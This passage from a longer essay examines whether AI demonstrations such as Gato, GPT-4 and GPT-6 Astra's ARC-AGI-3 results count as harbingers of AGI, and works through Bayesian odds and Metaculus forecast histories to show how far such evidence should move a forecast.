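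Gato's training transferred to new tasks, but not by much. Reed and colleagues tested this by holding back four tasks, then giving Gato some demonstrations of each. Its earlier training helped it learn some of them, but not an Atari boxing game, perhaps because the game looks so unlike everything else it had seen. On a real robot, it stacked unfamiliar shapes about half the time, roughly as often as an earlier specialist system.

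Two days after the announcement, Nando de Freitas, one of Gato's creators, wrote on Twitter, "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" This is close to a claim that the strict criterion had been met. But his list of remaining work included smarter memory and new kinds of data as well as bigger models, and other researchers would describe some of these items as missing ideas. There was also little evidence for the claim. The team had trained only three sizes of the network, and although the larger ones did better, they were tested mainly on tasks included in their training.

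DeepMind did not release the model. Researchers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, later tried to reproduce it. *Jack of All Trades, Master of Some* (2024) describes the result, a single open network that averaged about two thirds of its experts' scores on 157 tasks. The basic finding has therefore been reproduced outside DeepMind.

Gato met the any-evidence criterion and had every ability on Legg's list except sound. It is doubtful that it met the weak criterion, since imitating experts on familiar tasks is weak evidence that AGI will arrive within a few years. Contrary to de Freitas's view, Gato did not meet the strict criterion, and it was nowhere near AGI.

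### GPT-4 and the version nobody else could test

In March 2023 Sébastien Bubeck and thirteen colleagues at Microsoft published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. They argued that people could reasonably view GPT-4 as an "early (yet still incomplete)" version of an AGI, which is close to what "prototype" means. The team had access to GPT-4 while OpenAI was still developing it because Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI.

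Bubeck and colleagues worried that GPT-4 had been trained on the standard benchmarks, so they made up new tasks, a method they borrowed from psychology. The most famous was to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for coding diagrams. GPT-4 had been trained on text, and few people are likely to have published TikZ code for a unicorn. Its drawing was crude but recognisable. The team then deleted the code for the horn, altered the rest, and asked GPT-4 to add the horn back. It placed the horn on the head. This is better evidence than the drawing, because it is unlikely that a model that had only copied code could have located the head.

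Most of the paper consists of examples like this, chosen by people who had spent months with the model. Readers can't tell how many attempts failed. Bubeck and colleagues admitted that their approach was subjective and informal and might not satisfy the standards of scientific evaluation.

"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" gives a more mixed picture where it counts GPT-4's correct answers. One test used problems like 7 × 4 + 8 × 8. When GPT-4 had to answer at once, it was right 58% of the time with single-digit numbers and 12% of the time with numbers between 20 and 39. When the prompt told it to write out the steps, it was right every time with numbers up to 40. Either result alone would have badly misled people about whether GPT-4 could do arithmetic.

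"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" also tried to control for training data by testing GPT-4 on 100 programming problems that had appeared online after the model's training data ended. GPT-4 solved 38% on the first attempt, about the same as human users of the site. The engineer Horace He got more worrying results with the released model. He gave it easy problems from a different programming site, and it solved ten out of ten from before 2021 but none of ten recent ones. Twenty problems is a small sample, but a gap that wide is hard to explain without some memorisation. Perhaps both results are right, and GPT-4 could solve new problems from one site but relied partly on memorised answers for the other.

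The most serious objection was that outsiders could not test the same version of the model. That May, Cade Metz reported in the *New York Times* that outside experts could not verify the paper's claims, because the team had tested an early GPT-4 that OpenAI had not yet trained to avoid harmful output, and Microsoft said the public version was less powerful. Maarten Sap, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told Metz that big companies were using the research paper format for publicity. Bubeck said in a talk that the unicorn got worse once OpenAI began training the model for safety. A bad unicorn from the public GPT-4 could therefore mean that the Microsoft team had shown its best drawings or that the model had changed, and outsiders could not tell which.

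In the team's defence, hundreds of millions of people could soon use the public version, and it proved good at an unusually wide range of tasks, as the team had claimed. The individual examples remain unverified, so any one of them is weak evidence.

GPT-4 met the any-evidence criterion, and there is a good case that it met the weak one. It could not meet the strict criterion, because even its admirers, Bubeck and colleagues, wrote that further progress might require a new paradigm beyond predicting the next word. GPT-4 also wasn't AGI, as its low total score on Hendrycks and colleagues' later test confirms.

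### GPT-6 Astra and the two harnesses

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. ARC Prize, the outside non-profit foundation that runs the ARC-AGI tests, published results for the model the same day in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games with no instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do, guess the goal, and plan a way to reach it. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with a human baseline. ARC Prize set that baseline by testing about 500 members of the public and taking, for each level, the median number of actions among those who finished it. ARC Prize also states that humans can solve 100% of the games, which does not mean that a typical person scores 100%. OpenAI has estimated that the average tester would score about 48% on the public games, though it has an obvious interest in a low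 figure.

Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported that this harness discarded the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after each move and dropped the oldest part of the record of play once the record passed 175,000 characters. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the private reasoning and condenses long conversations, using features that the model's developer designed.

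| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

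Both headline figures are the best of six settings. This makes little difference for the Provider Adapter, where the worst setting still scored 96.7%. In the Standard harness, scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, so the best score alone gives too favorable an impression.

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the most widely shared comparison, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, used a different harness for each model. Like for like, the scores were 62.7% and 7.8%, which is still an enormous jump. The article's title goes too far, though, because the harness supplied memory but most of the remaining performance came from Astra itself. When OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same kind of help, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. Astra scored 99.9% on a different set of games, which ARC Prize does not publish, but the difference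 between the sets is unlikely to account for a gap of sixty points.

The better measure of Astra's abilities depends on what someone wants to know. The Provider Adapter seems fairer as a measure of what Astra can work out, because a person who forgot their train of thought after every move would play badly too. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should manage with the Standard harness, which better shows whether good notes can substitute for continual learning. Astra wrote impressive notes in a dense algebraic shorthand that it invented for each game, but its score fell by more than a third when it had to rely on them.

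Astra wrote its software tools during play in another setup, a harness called PRO-LONG that let it run code. In a maze game, it wrote separate programs for finding its way, fighting and predicting the guards' patrols. ARC Prize treats these as results for the model and its tools together, since the human testers had no such help.

Efficiency matters more here than usual because the foundation defines AGI as acquiring any skill a human can *as efficiently as a human can*. At its highest effort with the Provider Adapter, Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used about half as many actions. ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to keep separating people from machines, and it reported that it had been wrong. People were still far cheaper, however. The human testers cost about $12.78 for each game they attempted, so the $18,817 spent on one Astra run would have paid for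 nearly 1,500 human attempts.

Memorisation is a smaller worry than it was with GPT-4, because the games behind these scores are not on the internet. But 25 similar games are public, and a developer could train a model on those and on thousands of imitations. That would make the model good at this type of game without making it good at learning in general. Outsiders don't know whether OpenAI did this.

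Anyone can repeat part of the work, since the testing software is open and some of the games are public. The vendor behind Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, claims that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% in the vendor's own harness, compared with an official score of 30.16%. If that result holds on games the vendor had not seen, an older model with enough support could also do nearly everything Astra did, and Astra would look like a smaller advance.

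The games are also narrow, with fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize warns that they don't represent the open-endedness of the real world. When it launched the test, ARC Prize said that a perfect score would not prove AGI. It now calls Astra a step change and "meaningful progress towards generalization", but does not claim that Astra is AGI.

Astra easily meets the any-evidence criterion and very probably the weak one. The games don't test sound or bodily movement, so by themselves they can't show whether it meets Legg's list. It fails the strict criterion because the games don't show that the gap in continual learning has been closed.

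### The claim that AGI has arrived

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, went further than the foundation. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI and left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports his fuller remark, that people looking back in a couple of years might date AGI to about this model. Nobody can yet check this prediction about how people will judge the model later.

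Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, wrote on X without qualification that "AGI has arrived", but he didn't define the term. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) describes his financial interest in the claim. OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, Nvidia had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February, and Huang promised in the same post that another 400,000 chips were on the way. He was replying to the head of the company that built the data centre. On the same day OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay calling for extreme caution.

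Huang had made the claim before. On Lex Fridman's podcast in March, he said "I think we've achieved AGI" after Fridman asked when an AI could start a technology business and build it up to a value of $1 billion (Fortune, 2026). Huang added that Fridman hadn't said the company had to stay that valuable. Few researchers would accept this definition of AGI, but it gives people something to look for. Nobody has yet pointed to such a company. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, notes that Huang's September post didn't mention the benchmark.

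Gary Marcus answered within hours. Forrester quotes him as saying that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", and Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) reports his view that Astra falls short of the conventional definitions, despite its gains in areas such as programming. He had been more positive on launch day. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the model impressive and probably a genuine advance. He also felt vindicated, because he had argued for years that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world and he interpreted Astra's shorthand as one. He thought the key unknown was how robust the ability is, and he expected plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks. He also complained that enthusiasts but not sceptics had been given an early look at Astra.

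So Marcus also has something at stake, though less money. On this exchange he is mostly right. A claim without a definition can't be tested, and the best evidence for Astra comes from a test whose makers deny that it proves AGI. His worry about robustness is reasonable but unproven. An anecdote about the previous model, GPT-5.6, gives it some support. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that the model had moved his playlists from iTunes to Spotify, but that he had to supervise it for three hours.

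People had declared AGI well before Astra. In October 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in the magazine *Noema* that the language models of the day had already achieved the most important parts of AGI. They compared these models to ENIAC, the 1945 machine now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer despite its many flaws. In February 2026 the LessWrong post *AGI is Here* argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 were "minimum viable AGI" because they could think, plan, pursue goals and meaningfully attempt most human tasks. It answered the objection that neither model could make a peanut butter sandwich by blaming the harness, and said that a few weeks and some advances in robotics would fix the problem.

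Some commenters were not persuaded. One had found that the models' competence dropped steeply outside coding. Another thought the system was narrow AI if there was even one ordinary computer task that people could do and it couldn't. The author acknowledged in the end that he had written the post mostly because he was "freaking out", which is a good reason not to treat it as a measurement.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that people who make such claims confuse high scores on benchmarks, which developers can often game, with real-world flexibility. They argue that this flexibility is what people have always meant by general intelligence.

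### Who moved the goalposts

People who believe AGI is near often complain that whenever a system passes a test, sceptics say the test never mattered and propose a harder one. The complaint has some basis. In 2019 Marcus published examples of GPT-2 writing nonsense and concluded that it had no idea what it was talking about. The next year a LessWrong user tried the same examples on GPT-3 and reported that it handled all of them well. Marcus and Davis then designed new questions to be difficult for current systems.

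Whether it is fair for a sceptic to cite new failures after old ones are fixed depends on what the sceptic had claimed. Someone who says that a system lacks common sense can reasonably look for new failures, because one patched example doesn't show that the general problem has gone. But if any new failure is enough to sustain the claim and no list of successes could refute it, the claim can't be proved wrong and so isn't worth much. Sceptics can avoid this by writing down in advance what would count against their claim.

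Forrester accuses Marcus of failing to do this, saying he helped write *A Definition of AGI*, with its standard of a well-educated adult, and then shifted to a list of ten tasks, several of which look more like superintelligence. Forrester has the order wrong. Marcus dates the ten tasks to a bet he made with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, at the end of 2024, and *A Definition of AGI* came out in October 2025. Both existed long before Astra, so he didn't invent either to exclude it.

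The complaint about difficulty is fairer. The tasks include writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay and making a Nobel-calibre discovery, which hardly any educated adult can do. A system could fail several of the ten and still match people across most cognitive tasks. Other tasks are ordinary, such as knowing when to laugh at a film or mastering a new video game within hours. AI may be close to doing the video game task. In July, OpenAI pointed to a run in which GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game that came out after the model's training data ended. But that is only one game, and the bet requires roughly "almost any new video game".

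The foundation behind ARC-AGI could face a similar criticism, since it is already planning harder tests now that Astra has beaten ARC-AGI-3. Its defence is better than most, because it stated the test's limits before anyone had done well on it.

Believers also change their criteria, usually making them easier to meet. Huang defined AGI in terms of a billion-dollar company in March, but gave no definition in September. *AGI is Here* bases its criteria on a guess, made in 2026, about what its author would probably have said in 2018, and it is hard to make that guess without being influenced by what the models can now do. Forrester did better by publishing its criteria thirteen months before Astra, although it also judged for itself whether they had been met. Marcus and Brundage have less room to adjust because their bet names ten tasks and runs until the end of 2027. By Marcus's account, no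 AI had managed any of the tasks when Astra came out.

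## Working out how far a demonstration should move a forecast

A person who has examined a demonstration and accepts what it shows still has to decide whether it should move their forecast by two percentage points or by fifty. Intuition is a poor guide, because a striking demonstration feels like strong evidence whether or not it is. Bayes' rule gives an answer from the person's starting forecast and two other numbers, both of which are hard to estimate.

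### Bayes' rule in odds form

The arithmetic is simplest with odds. A probability of 20% equals odds of 1 to 4, or one chance that something happens for every four that it doesn't. The probability is the first number divided by the sum of the two. In the medical example in *Introduction to Bayes rule odds form*, a patient's odds of being sick are 3 to 4, so the probability is 3/7, or about 43%.

The rule, in the form that appears in the University of Dundee's *Bayes’ rule*, is

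posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds.

The prior odds are the odds before the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

Take an invented forecaster who gives AGI within ten years a 20% chance and is waiting to see whether a demonstration that meets the weak criterion appears in the next two years. The forecaster guesses that one would appear in 60% of the worlds where AGI comes within ten years, and in 30% of the worlds where it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is 60/30 = 2. If the demonstration appears, the odds become

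2 × 1/4 = 2/4, which is a probability of 2/6 ≈ 33%.

If two years pass without one, the forecaster compares the chances of seeing nothing, which are 40% and 70%:

(40/70) × 1/4 = 1/7, which is a probability of 1/8 = 12.5%.

The same steps work for the strict criterion. The forecaster guesses that a demonstration meeting it would appear in 30% of the worlds where AGI is coming and in 1% of the others.

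| | Weak criterion | Strict criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a demonstration if AGI comes within ten years | 60% | 30% |
| Chance of one if it doesn't | 30% | 1% |
| Likelihood ratio if one appears | 2 | 30 |
| Forecast if one appears | 33% | 88% |
| Forecast if none appears | 12.5% | 15% |

The strict criterion moves the forecast so much mainly because of the 1% figure. To accept that figure, the forecaster must think people hardly ever mistake an incomplete prototype for one that clearly lacks nothing. If overconfident builders and excited panels would make that mistake in 10% of the worlds where AGI is far off, the likelihood ratio falls from 30 to 3 and the forecast rises only to 43%. People usually argue about how impressive a prototype is, but it matters at least as much how often something equally impressive would appear even if AGI were far off.

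The forecasts in the table also have to balance. The chance that the weak demonstration appears at all is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 30% = 36%, and the average of the two possible later forecasts is

0.36 × 33.3% + 0.64 × 12.5% = 20%,

which is where the forecaster started. *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, a LessWrong essay, is named after this law. If seeing something would raise a forecast, failing to see it must lower it. The site's reference entry, *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, adds that a small chance of strong evidence one way must be balanced by a large chance of weak evidence the other way. That is the pattern for the strict criterion, where the forecaster has a 7% chance of jumping to 88% and a 93% chance of slipping to 15%.

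Paul Christiano described a real bet with Yudkowsky about AI in terms of bits of evidence. He wrote that a win for Yudkowsky would be one bit of evidence for Yudkowsky's position, and a loss would be an eighth of a bit against it. One bit doubles the odds, while an eighth of a bit changes them by about 9%.

### What a yes-or-no label leaves out

Two people whose forecasts both reach 33% can disagree about whether the demonstration was a harbinger, as with GPT-3 in 2020, because one requires only a doubling of the odds and the other something closer to a thirtyfold increase.

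People can also agree that a demonstration is a harbinger of AGI and still have very different forecasts. If one person starts at 2% and another at 60%, and both accept a likelihood ratio of 2, they end at about 4% and 75%.

Using two labels makes it easy to count the same evidence twice, because a demonstration that meets the strict criterion also meets the weak one. A forecaster who has moved to 33% because a demonstration met the weak criterion, and then learns that it also meets the strict one, might multiply the odds by 30 and arrive at 94%. The correct figure is still 88%, because the move to 33% already counted part of the evidence.

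If nothing that meets the strict criterion turns up, the forecaster should move most of the way back to the original forecast. On the invented numbers, a demonstration that meets only the weak criterion appears in 30% of the worlds where AGI is coming (60% minus 30%) and in 29% of the others (30% minus 1%). These percentages are nearly equal, so the forecast ends at about 20.5%. Other numbers would give a less extreme result, but a weak demonstration is exciting partly because it might turn out to meet the strict criterion too.

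### Whether the AI was good or the task was easy

In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Some people had expected that to require progress towards general intelligence. Yudkowsky argues in his 2017 essay that people learned something about AI from the match but more about chess, which computers could play surprisingly well without general techniques. Deep Blue searched around 200 million positions a second and scored them with rules that its engineers had tuned for chess, methods that didn't help computers with unrelated tasks such as reading a letter.

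He expects this to happen regularly. Nobody knows beforehand how much thinking a task requires or how easy it is to cheat at, so the first impressive tasks that machines manage will tend to be the ones whose difficulty people overestimated most.

Yudkowsky, by contrast, thought AlphaGo's design used fairly general techniques that DeepMind had applied to Go, so he concluded that existing methods would go further towards generality than he had expected. He also became less impressed by the human brain, because he would have expected its general learning ability to be hard to match in a game like Go. DeepMind's next programs supported him on the first point. By the end of 2017, AlphaZero had learned chess, shogi and Go with one method and without studying human games.

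The invented forecaster's example shows how much this distinction matters. Suppose researchers would find a shortcut to the demonstrated task in 25% of worlds, whether or not AGI is coming, and would solve it with general methods in 35% of the worlds where AGI is coming and 5% of the others. The totals are still 60% and 30%, so the news that a machine has done the task still moves the forecast from 20% to 33%. If the forecaster then learns that the machine used a shortcut, the likelihood ratio is 25/25 = 1 and the forecast returns to 20%. If it used a general method, the ratio is 35/5 = 7 and the forecast rises to 64%. The forecaster therefore has good reason to wait for the technical details before moving the forecast very far.

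How much a person learns from a demonstration also depends on what they already expected. Christiano says that in 2013 he expected a program to beat the best Go players within a few years, because he had extrapolated the trend. He believes Yudkowsky gave this a lower probability and thought it would take a new insight. If that is right, AlphaGo should have changed Yudkowsky's forecast more than Christiano's, and both could have been reasoning correctly.

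One reader of GPT-3's output in 2020 made an argument that conflicts with the Deep Blue lesson. This reader was most moved by GPT-3 working out from its prompt that it should write Harry Potter parodies in different styles, but wasn't sure whether that took reasoning or only very good mimicry. If mimicry was enough for something that had seemed to need reasoning, the reader argued, then perhaps reasoning mattered less than people thought, and that too was a reason to expect AGI sooner.

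A demonstration should move a forecast more if the same method also succeeds on tasks that its developers didn't have in mind. Deep Blue relied on a shortcut that worked only for chess, which shows that chess is easy. GPT-3's method kept working on new kinds of task, which suggests that a lot of what people call intelligence is easier than it looks.

Yudkowsky refused to say whether AlphaGo meant that AGI was ten years away. He wrote that somebody who had watched a thousand Earths might know how reliable a sign it was, but nobody has. In March 2026, ten years after AlphaGo's best-known match, people were still arguing over whether any system was AGI, but that is evidence from only one Earth.

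### Naming the evidence in advance

After a demonstration, people can nearly always find a reason not to change their forecast. Skeptics can conclude that the machine cheated at a hard task or, if it didn't cheat, that the task wasn't so hard. Enthusiasts can count a success as proof of progress and blame a failure on a bad harness.

The LessWrong essay on expected evidence gives an extreme case involving Friedrich Spee, who heard the confessions of people accused of witchcraft. If an accused woman fled, her accusers took it as proof of guilt. If she stayed, they said the devil had kept her from leaving. Spee could see the fault because he had watched many trials and heard both arguments, whereas someone who followed a single trial would hear only one. As the essay points out, this is why scientists write down their predictions before an experiment.

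Yudkowsky once tried to get AI researchers to do something similar. At a conference where a panel of famous researchers had mostly agreed that AGI was far off, he asked them for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do in the next two years. After a silence, two answered. One said that a robot would not put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking any. The other said that no program would score 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas (the pronoun puzzles), where the best results were then between 50 and 60%. Within months a program had scored about 70%. The prediction still held, but people could now see how close it was to failing. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggested regularly asking researchers this question, along with what would alarm them and how much warning that would give.

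Yudkowsky's own forecasts have drawn the same complaint. *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, published in May 2022, criticized him for mocking Metaculus forecasters who moved slowly in directions he thought obvious, when he had not published comparable forecasts himself. It asks forecasters to register their predictions beforehand, word them clearly enough for everyone to agree on the outcome, give probabilities, and make enough predictions to rule out luck.

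His defenders replied that trusting only registered predictions was too narrow, because most of what people know comes from fitting explanations to things that have already happened. When a surprising result arrives, they argued, it's reasonable to ask how likely it would have been under each view, even if nobody wrote down an estimate beforehand. They're right that people can't do without these later estimates. Hardly anybody, for example, had listed learning from a few examples in a prompt as something to watch for before GPT-3 did it. But such estimates are easy to skew, so they deserve less weight than a number somebody committed to in advance.

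Another LessWrong discussion has a good example of a partial commitment. One participant doubted that language models would ever fully automate programming. Another complained that nothing short of the end of the world seemed able to count against this view. The doubter replied that the view allowed for models hitting a wall at any time, so it lost a little support each day they didn't, but that each day's likelihood ratio was small. The doubter also said it would be a real surprise if models improved smoothly until they could build projects as complex as Twitter without help.

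The doubter shouldn't treat each day's loss as zero, because small ratios compound, as they did for the ten systems that each multiplied the odds by 1.25.

### Counting the missing breakthroughs

It is hard to guess how often a demonstration would appear in worlds where AGI is coming. It may be easier to guess how many breakthroughs are missing and how long each would take. The model below is also invented, and it is based on more optimistic beliefs than those of the forecaster who began at 20%.

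Suppose there is a 10% chance that AGI needs no more breakthroughs, and a 30% chance each that it needs one, two or three more. Researchers make them one after another, each takes five years on average, and two years of engineering follow the last one. The breakthroughs arrive by a Poisson process, so the chance of one in the next month is always the same, however long researchers have been trying.

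To get AGI within ten years, researchers must make all the missing breakthroughs in the first eight. In eight years they would make 8/5 = 1.6 on average, and the chances of making enough are

- at least one: 1 − e^(−1.6) ≈ 80%
- at least two: 1 − e^(−1.6) × (1 + 1.6) ≈ 48%
- at least three: 1 − e^(−1.6) × (1 + 1.6 + 1.6²/2) ≈ 22%

If nothing is missing, AGI arrives in two years. The overall chance of AGI within ten years is therefore

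0.1 × 100% + 0.3 × 80% + 0.3 × 48% + 0.3 × 22% ≈ 55%.

This person is 90% sure that AGI needs at least one more breakthrough, and still thinks it more likely than not within ten years.

Now suppose a prototype supplies one of the missing ideas. Where one was missing, none is now, and so on down the list. The forecast becomes

0.4 × 100% + 0.3 × 80% + 0.3 × 48% ≈ 78%.

(A purist would also drop the possibility that nothing had been missing in the first place, which gives 76%.)

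If the prototype instead shows that nothing is missing, the model gives 100%. No real forecast should go that high. The result is 100% only because the model assumes that engineering always takes exactly two years, with no chance of a war, a ban or a collapse in funding. If there were a one-in-five chance of such events delaying AGI past the ten years, the forecast would be 80%.

A genuine breakthrough can also leave the forecast about where it was. Suppose the prototype supplies one idea but, in doing so, exposes a problem nobody had counted, which needs an idea of its own. The count goes down by one and up by one, and the forecast is

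0.4 × 80% + 0.3 × 48% + 0.3 × 22% ≈ 53%,

two points below where it began. If it exposes two such problems, the forecast falls to about 28%, even though the field has just had a real success. This is the arithmetic behind Yudkowsky's remark that after the next breakthrough people still won't know how many remain. It applies only to gaps that the person had not already counted. Somebody who had listed continual learning as missing before reasoning models appeared had no reason to subtract anything when critics went on complaining about it afterwards.

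The model is memoryless, so a year without a breakthrough would barely change the chance of AGI within the following ten years. It would lower the chance of AGI by the original deadline from 55% to about 51%, because one less year would remain.

The model also leaves out several things that could matter more than one missing idea. If separate teams worked on all the gaps at once, and each gap still took five years on average, the starting forecast would be about 68% instead of 55%. AI might also speed up the research. A prototype that supplied no missing idea but halved the average time for each would raise the forecast from 55% to 82%, a larger increase than supplying an idea gives. But the remaining problems may be the hardest ones, and if each takes ten years on average, the starting forecast is only 34%. A person using a model like this should therefore ask whether a demonstration closes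 a gap and whether it changes how fast people can close the rest.

### How forecasts have moved

Forecasters' records show how far people have shifted their forecasts in practice. The longest public series is the median forecast on Metaculus's question about the first weakly general AI, which is a lower bar than AGI.

| System | Median before | Median after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (May 2020) | 2050, in early 2020 | 2032, in August 2020 | About 18 years earlier |
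| Gato (May 2022) | January 2032, on 21 April | January 2029, on 19 June | 3 years earlier |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | October 2027, on 9 December 2022 | January 2026, soon after release | 21 months earlier |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | August 2028, on 26 July | September 2027, in October | Almost a year earlier |

The figures around Gato and the one before GPT-4 come from *The end of the world is getting nearer* (2022), a blog post whose author occasionally noted the median. The earliest figure and the one after GPT-4 come from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*.

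The shifts get smaller in years mainly because forecasters already expected a shorter wait. As a share of the remaining wait, Astra's shift was one of the largest. Forecasters had expected weakly general AI in about two years and then expected it in less than one, a cut of more than half. GPT-3 cut the expected wait from about thirty years to about twelve.

A change in the median forecast doesn't directly give a likelihood ratio, but the Metaculus forecasts allow a rough estimate for Astra. On 20 June 2026 the median was 23 June 2028, so forecasters gave weakly general AI a 50% chance of arriving by that date. In October the median was September 2027, and forecasters gave a 75% chance of arrival before November 2029. A straight line between those two October points gives about a 60% chance by June 2028. The odds of arrival by then rose from 1:1 to about 3:2, so everything that happened over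 the summer, including Astra, had a combined likelihood ratio of roughly 1.5. That is less than the ratio of 2 in the invented example of the weak criterion.

A small change in a forecast's median date can reflect a large change in the odds for a given year. In *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up*, Irpan (2020) revised his 2015 forecast for AI that can do at least 95% of economically valuable work. His 50% date moved by only five years, from 2050 to 2045. But he had previously given a 10% chance of such AI by 2045, so raising that to 50% multiplied the odds by nine. His 90% date stayed at 2070. The revision covered five years of evidence, and he warned that he had no argument for moving his 10% date by ten years rather than five or fifteen.

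### The reasons forecasters gave

Few forecasters explain why they change their forecasts, and those who do give very different explanations. One reader of the GPT-3 results felt a surge of panic that the end might be near, then decided the panic was mostly unwarranted because GPT-3 was roughly what they would have expected after GPT-2. They reasoned that if GPT-3 still seemed to call for a shorter timeline, they had misjudged GPT-2 the year before.

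After Gato, a Metaculus forecaster moved their median from 2034 to 2026 for a reason that had little to do with AGI being near. Their main doubt had been whether anybody would bother to combine language and game playing in a single system, as the question requires, and Gato removed that doubt by doing both. The change was sensible for a forecast about the question's conditions, but it would be a mistake to read the new median as a forecast about AGI.

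People disagreed about whether GPT-4 should have changed anyone's forecast. Some said that anyone who had been paying attention should have expected it since GPT-3. A commenter under *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* answered that most people couldn't have known, because news about the models, before the public could use them, sounded as breathless as news about crypto scams or IBM's Watson. People could tell that GPT-4 worked only by trying it. The evidence was therefore new to that commenter in 2023, even if people inside the laboratories already had it.

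Metaculus's list of questions gives the medians after Astra but not the forecasters' reasons. They may have been reacting to Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3, to Brockman and Huang announcing that AGI had arrived, or to something else that happened in the ten weeks between the two readings.

### Reading cause into timing

The dates don't support reading the table as a list of each system's effect on the forecasts. The largest fall of 2022 came before Gato, when the median dropped from about 2042 around the beginning of April to January 2032 by 21 April. Several notable papers had appeared in the weeks before, including one on PaLM, a large language model from Google. Gato came out on 12 May, and the three-year fall that followed was the tail end of a much bigger drop. On 19 April, the median moved from November to June 2032 in under three hours, too fast for anyone to have learned much about AI.

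ChatGPT is a useful comparison because it got far more public attention than Gato. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives the medians at the end of October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, as 2028 for weakly general AI and 2040 for the first general AI system. Nine days after the release, the median for weakly general AI was October 2027. The blogger who recorded this concluded that ChatGPT had moved the forecast little, if at all. By the time GPT-4 was out, the median for the first general AI system had fallen to October 2031, but these readings don't show how much of that drop was due to GPT-4 and how much was a delayed reaction to ChatGPT.

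The people answering also changed. The weaker question began with about 20 forecasters and had 747 by spring 2023. About 60 people joined within a few days in April 2022, so the median may have moved because the newcomers had shorter timelines, not because existing forecasters changed their minds. Metaculus gives recent predictions more weight, and according to one forecaster, about √*n* new predictions are enough to substantially move the median of a question with *n* participants. With 298 participants that was about 18 people, so the 60 newcomers could have moved the median by themselves. Forecasters also copy each other, which makes agreement among hundreds of them weaker evidence than it would be if they forecast independently. The one who moved to 2026 after Gato admitted to deferring somewhat to the community.

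Forecasts sometimes move without any event to explain them. The median fell to 2032 in the summer of 2020, then rose to 2036 by February 2021, as *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) recorded, and to 2047 by that October. Nobody had shown that GPT-3 was worse than people had thought. One forum reader suggested that forecasters had expected a GPT-4 and reacted when it didn't come. If so, they were right to treat its absence as evidence, but this is only a guess. On the stronger question, the medians drifted later through 2021 and then seemed to reverse sharply in December. A commenter pointed out that the obvious possible causes all came in 2022. Another thought the data were too noisy to show in which month the reversal happened.

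A trend in the medians is no easier to use. In spring 2023, somebody fitted a straight line to the medians for the stronger question and found that the predicted date was getting about 5.5 years closer each year. Extended forward, the line predicted AGI on 9 October 2025. A line fitted only to data since the start of 2022 predicted it on 31 October 2023. By late October 2025, the median was June 2033, later than it had been when they drew the lines.

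Metaculus had also asked forecasters to predict where the forecast was heading. *As of July 1, 2022, when will top forecasters expect the first* (2020) closed in April 2022 with a median of May 2035. The answer turned out to be June 2030, earlier than the range in which the crowd had put half its probability. Yudkowsky could claim this as a case of forecasters moving in a direction they should have foreseen. But between October 2025 and June 2026, the median for weakly general AI moved eight months later, even though the models kept improving. Anyone who expected the date to keep getting closer would have been wrong about those months, then right again after Astra.

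A better way to measure how a demonstration changes forecasts is to ask the same people beforehand. A site could ask its forecasters for their current median, then for what their median would be if some model scored above 90% on a named test by a named date, and if none did. Their answers would amount to likelihood ratios committed to in advance. When the result came in, anyone could compare how far the forecasters moved with how far they had said they would.

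## Deciding what a harbinger should trigger

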